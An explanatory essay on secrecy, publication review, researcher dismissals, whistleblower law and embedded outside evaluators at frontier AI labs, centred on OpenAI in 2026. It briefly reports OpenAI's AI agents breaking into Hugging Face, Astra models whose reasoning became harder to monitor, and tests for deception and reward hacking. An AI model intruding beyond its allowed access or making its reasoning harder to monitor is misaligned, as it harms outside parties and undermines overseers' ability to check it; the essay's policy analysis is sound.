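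DePue's "can't" is still too strong. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other research workloads had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. But OpenAI was responding to a serious incident and to danger from its own models, so the pause doesn't show that it would accept a similar delay to guard against spies.

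OpenAI also estimated that one of its new controls, continuous monitoring of its models, adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No similar estimate exists for tenting, which may be because the conversations it prevents are much harder to measure than computing power.

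### Evidence from the Second World War

Wartime patents provide better numbers, though from a very different setting. During World War II, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 could therefore stay secret for about five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to study how secrecy affected later inventions. It compared secret patents with non-secret ones from the same year and technology class, because the government tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy.

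Among patents from firms outside the government's war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, relative to non-secret patents from the same years. The gap came from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work on these inventions for a few years, but not permanently. The policy also seems to have kept the inventions secret, since new technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

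For firms that did war research under government contract, Gross found no detectable effect. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it, which might explain the difference. If so, a lab could avoid much of the slowdown by making it easy to give access to people who need it. The explanation is uncertain, though, because contractors also had the government as a customer, which gave them more reason to continue the work.

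Gross studied secrecy between firms, so the results are limited evidence about compartmentalization within one. The study found no effect on how often firms cited their own secret patents, presumably because their engineers could still use what they knew. Tenting makes colleagues more like employees of separate firms, but they still share managers, tools and a common goal. The secrecy orders also denied firms their patents and the chance to profit from them, so weaker incentives may have caused some of the damage. The citation data begin only in 1947, and patent examiners chose most of the citations.

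The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a closer match because it compartmentalized information within a single research effort, but the evidence from it is mostly anecdotal. The physicist Richard Feynman told two of the best-known stories about thirty years later, and nobody can test his recollections.

*Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman's account of his time at the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, describes a group of young army technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. Feynman says that after he got permission to explain the purpose, they began to work nights and invent better methods. They had taken nine months to solve three problems, and now solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Other changes may have contributed, since Feynman had just taken charge of the group and it had found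 a way to run several problems at once. The explanation itself may have helped more by motivating the technicians than by informing them. Researchers at AI labs generally know what they are working on, so removing compartments there is unlikely to produce a similar jump.

In Feynman's other story, staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, did not know how much of it they could safely keep in one place, or that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. He says secrecy had kept this physics from them, and they could make the plant safe only after Los Alamos explained it. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he went to Oak Ridge to help with safety measures, but not the details of his story.

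Openness also created a security risk. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with full clearance at Los Alamos, was passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartmentalization might have kept him from learning about other groups' work, but he could still have passed on what he knew from his own.

### Can safety researchers see what they need to check?

AI labs could repeat the mistake at Oak Ridge if need-to-know rules keep safety researchers from learning facts they need. For example, researchers may need to know how a lab trained a model to explain why it behaves badly, but training methods are often among the lab's most closely guarded secrets.

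Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had helped investigate why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. That question seems hard to answer without knowing what had changed in training. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that people close to the risks must be able to work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with outsiders.

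The letter is weak evidence that tenting has blocked safety work. Its authors do not complain that OpenAI kept a model or finding from them, and the investigations they describe suggest they had deep access. They worry more that fear and unclear rules will stop their former colleagues from speaking openly. They were also in a dispute with the company when they wrote the letter.

Their experience may not apply at other labs. The Anthropic employees who can read its full Risk Reports may or may not include everyone who works on safety. It is even less clear from outside what safety staff at Google DeepMind can see.

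The simplest remedy is to give safety researchers access to every project they have to check. They would then have some of the broadest access in the company, which would make them valuable targets for spies and might lead the lab to monitor them more closely than other staff. A lab could instead have someone already on the project run the tests and report the results. That would protect the secret, but the safety researcher would have to know what to ask for and trust that colleague to report bad news about the project.

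## What may lab researchers publish or discuss with outsiders?

Researchers at a frontier lab must get a paper through publication review before they can release it. Labs publish little about how this works, but typically the author sends a draft to managers, who decide whether the company wants the result known. Security staff may check it for algorithmic secrets, lawyers for inventions to patent, and communications staff for anything embarrassing. Reviewers can ask for cuts or a delay, or block the paper.

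In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its review of research papers much stricter. The company held back generative AI papers it considered "strategic" for six months, and authors often had to convince several colleagues that publishing was worthwhile. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it described. Google DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

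Google has not released the rules themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether the six-month wait still applies. Other labs have become more guarded too. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Anthropic wrote that year that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Meta was long the most open of the big labs, but *The Information* reported in October 2025 that papers from its main research division now needed an extra review. All four companies still publish safety research.

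### Security, competition or reputation?

OpenAI said it left details out of its GPT-4 report because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The same publication rule can serve both purposes and also protect the company's image. An author whose paper is held up may never learn which of these mattered, but it helps to ask what change would make the paper acceptable.

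Removing some details is often enough to address security concerns. Researchers can leave the working prompt out of a paper about a jailbreak, or wait to publish until the lab has fixed the flaw. A fixed delay makes sense for protecting a competitive advantage, because a secret loses value as rivals catch up. Google DeepMind's six-month delay fits this motive better than security, since instructions for something dangerous are still dangerous six months later.

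Labs may also withhold research because its conclusions could hurt their reputation. One Google DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* that the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially GPT-4. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that an economist had left partly for that reason. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research team. A study of job losses contains little that a spy could use, so security would be a poor reason to withhold one.

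Some papers raise all three worries. A finding that a new training method makes a model harder to monitor would embarrass the lab and reveal the method to competitors. Labs could at least require reviewers to give their reason in writing, which would make it harder to use security as an excuse.

### What researchers lose

University hiring committees judge candidates largely by their papers, and by letters from outside experts who have read them. Someone who spends five years on secret work at a lab may do excellent research but have almost nothing to show a committee. Colleagues can praise them but can't describe the results. This matters most for people who join straight after a doctorate, since a famous researcher can probably return to a university anyway. Even a six-month delay can deprive an author of credit if another group publishes the same idea first.

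Some researchers leave over publishing constraints. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave them as one reason for his departure in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He accepted that companies need some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but found they had become too much for him.

High pay partly compensates researchers for limits on publishing. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer less money. Frontier labs pay far more than universities, so many researchers may consider the exchange fair. But people outside the labs also lose access to the unpublished research, and they receive no compensation.

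Those people include university researchers, who can't check results that labs don't publish. A university group could test the answers of OpenAI's Astra models, for example, but could not examine the training that produced their harder-to-monitor reasoning. Academics also spend time and grant money rediscovering what labs already know, including which methods fail. Openly released weights help because anyone can study the model's internals, but the weights alone don't reveal which training choices produced a behaviour.

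### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Talking to outsiders is riskier for an employee than submitting a paper, because nobody reviews a conversation in advance. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later the three posted their open letter, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies, on Balesni's website. Their accounts involve three different kinds of conduct.

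Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was developing its policies in real time, and he made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. He could have made that effort and still shared something his managers believed he should not have.

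Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he coordinated this with board members and top executives, checked with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He therefore agrees that he shared materials with outsiders, so the dispute is presumably about what the materials contained or who had approved them. He believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He has not made public any direct evidence of that motive.

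Wang's case does not involve outsiders. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If this is accurate, OpenAI dismissed her even though she had tried to follow the need-to-know rule by giving up access she no longer needed.

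All three deny leaking the concerns about monitoring Astra that *The Information* reported in September 2026. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation that OpenAI never put to them.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News reported the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, but did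 not identify the material.

The two sides contradict each other most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe policies that the company was still working out. OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the policies with their dates, but it has not. Nor has it disclosed which documents or messages broke them, who received anything, or what harm followed. The researchers have not published what Korbak told METR, what Balesni shared, or what was in the email that Wang opened, and they may have no right to.

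Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. A lab has good reason to dismiss people who repeatedly mishandle secrets, even if they meant well. But OpenAI's assurance that it did not punish anyone for speaking out does little to help a colleague decide what to tell METR. That colleague knows only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that two of them dealt with outsiders as part of their work.

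The dismissed employees who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Balesni's former employer, Apollo Research.

### Earlier disputes, and the clause at Google DeepMind

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said, in an account that Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #8*, that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. After a security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and the company reprimanded him. He said OpenAI later dismissed him over a planning document he had sent to three outside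 researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

More than two years later, Balesni offers almost the same defence, that he took out the sensitive parts and followed the norms of the time. Both men may be wrong about what was sensitive, but the similarity of their defences suggests that OpenAI had not made it clear enough who decides.

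In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also required them to keep its existence secret. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity and released most former employees from the terms.

Press reports often confuse non-disparagement agreements with confidentiality agreements. A lab needs confidentiality agreements to protect secret information, such as an unpublished training method. A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism of the company, even criticism that uses only public facts. It does nothing to stop theft and protects only the company's reputation.

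In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up an anonymous way to report risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of the dangers they had seen. The lack of detail made the warning less persuasive, but people bound by confidentiality can hardly provide it.

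In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff asked managers to remove a non-disparagement clause that many of them in London had signed and that continues to apply after they leave. UK staff had checked their contracts after two researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Before the request, dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to *Washington Post* reporting recounted in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

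Google answered that it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave and that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. This compromise is odd because if Google will not enforce the clause, it loses nothing by releasing the people who signed it. Former employees also can't be sure that future managers will keep a spokesperson's promise. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

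Removing this restriction would let former staff criticise Google's decisions in public. They would still have to keep unpublished results secret, so the public would not necessarily get more evidence.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most directly relevant US law. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. The conditions are narrow:

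- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules.
- They must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem.

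A catastrophic risk here means roughly a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

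These protections do not cover disclosures to a journalist, a university researcher or METR. They also exclude contractors and engineers who train models but have no safety duties. A broader California law protects almost any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager, but many AI dangers involve no legal violation. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to the press.

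SB 53's whistleblower protections probably covered Korbak and Balesni's jobs, but the law does not list METR or rival companies among the permitted recipients of disclosures. They would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warnings they gave to managers, but they do not make that legal claim in their letter. Wang says in her defence that she opened an email by accident, which is not a whistleblowing matter.

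The UK's Employment Rights Act covers more people and more subjects. It protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing, in the public interest, a danger to someone's health or safety, and it cancels any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure. This is one reason Google's clause may be partly unenforceable. But a worker who goes to the press must meet stricter conditions than one who goes to an employer or regulator. General criticism of a company's strategy might not count as a disclosure, and few people will want to risk a legal dispute with Google to find out.

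### Ways to share under security

Whistleblower law is meant for reporting serious wrongdoing, but most of researchers' exchanges with outsiders are routine. Researchers need routine permission for these exchanges, such as asking an expert whether a test is sound.

The easiest improvement is a written disclosure rule. It would list what staff may share with each outside organisation, who can approve anything else and how quickly they must answer, and it would protect staff who acted on an approval. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. A dated rule would probably have helped both OpenAI and Korbak by showing whether he had broken it. Balesni would also have known whether his managers' agreement was enough. No rule can cover every question in a fast investigation, so the named approver has to be available. Wang only needed IT to remove her access when she asked.

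Redacted reports let a lab publish its findings without its secrets. They work well if someone independent reads the full text and can state publicly whether the cuts hide anything important. Otherwise readers have to trust the company that made the cuts. Balesni says he did his own redaction, which is risky because a writer may not know what a competitor could learn from the document. OpenAI could use the same method for the dismissals by having an independent lawyer read the evidence and publish a conclusion without naming the secrets.

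A lab can also give outsiders inside access. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Ten days later the company published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, which include giving it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. The assessment protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

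In a six-week pilot, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). They will report to the company and the public, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think this falls far short of the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that they do not get employee-level access. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The critics seem right that the agreements fall short. Six weeks on an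 agreed subject is useful, but an employee stays for years and can notice a problem nobody planned to study.

There are security reasons for these limits, though. Spies could target an evaluator who has an employee's access, as they could any employee. A lab can reasonably vet evaluators, keep documents on its own machines and grant only the access each assessment needs. It can also reasonably ask for time to repair a flaw before publication if attackers could exploit it. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's safety tests are poor, and a firm deadline would prevent the company from using a repair period to block publication indefinitely.

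If METR's staff had worked on site, they could have read the records themselves instead of relying on Korbak to pass information out, which might have spared him some trouble. They would still have needed employees to explain the records, and those employees would have needed to know what they were allowed to say.

This arrangement would have helped Balesni less, because his work required several rival companies to share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A similar channel for monitorability would let companies agree in advance what their researchers may share, so that no employee has to make that judgement alone.
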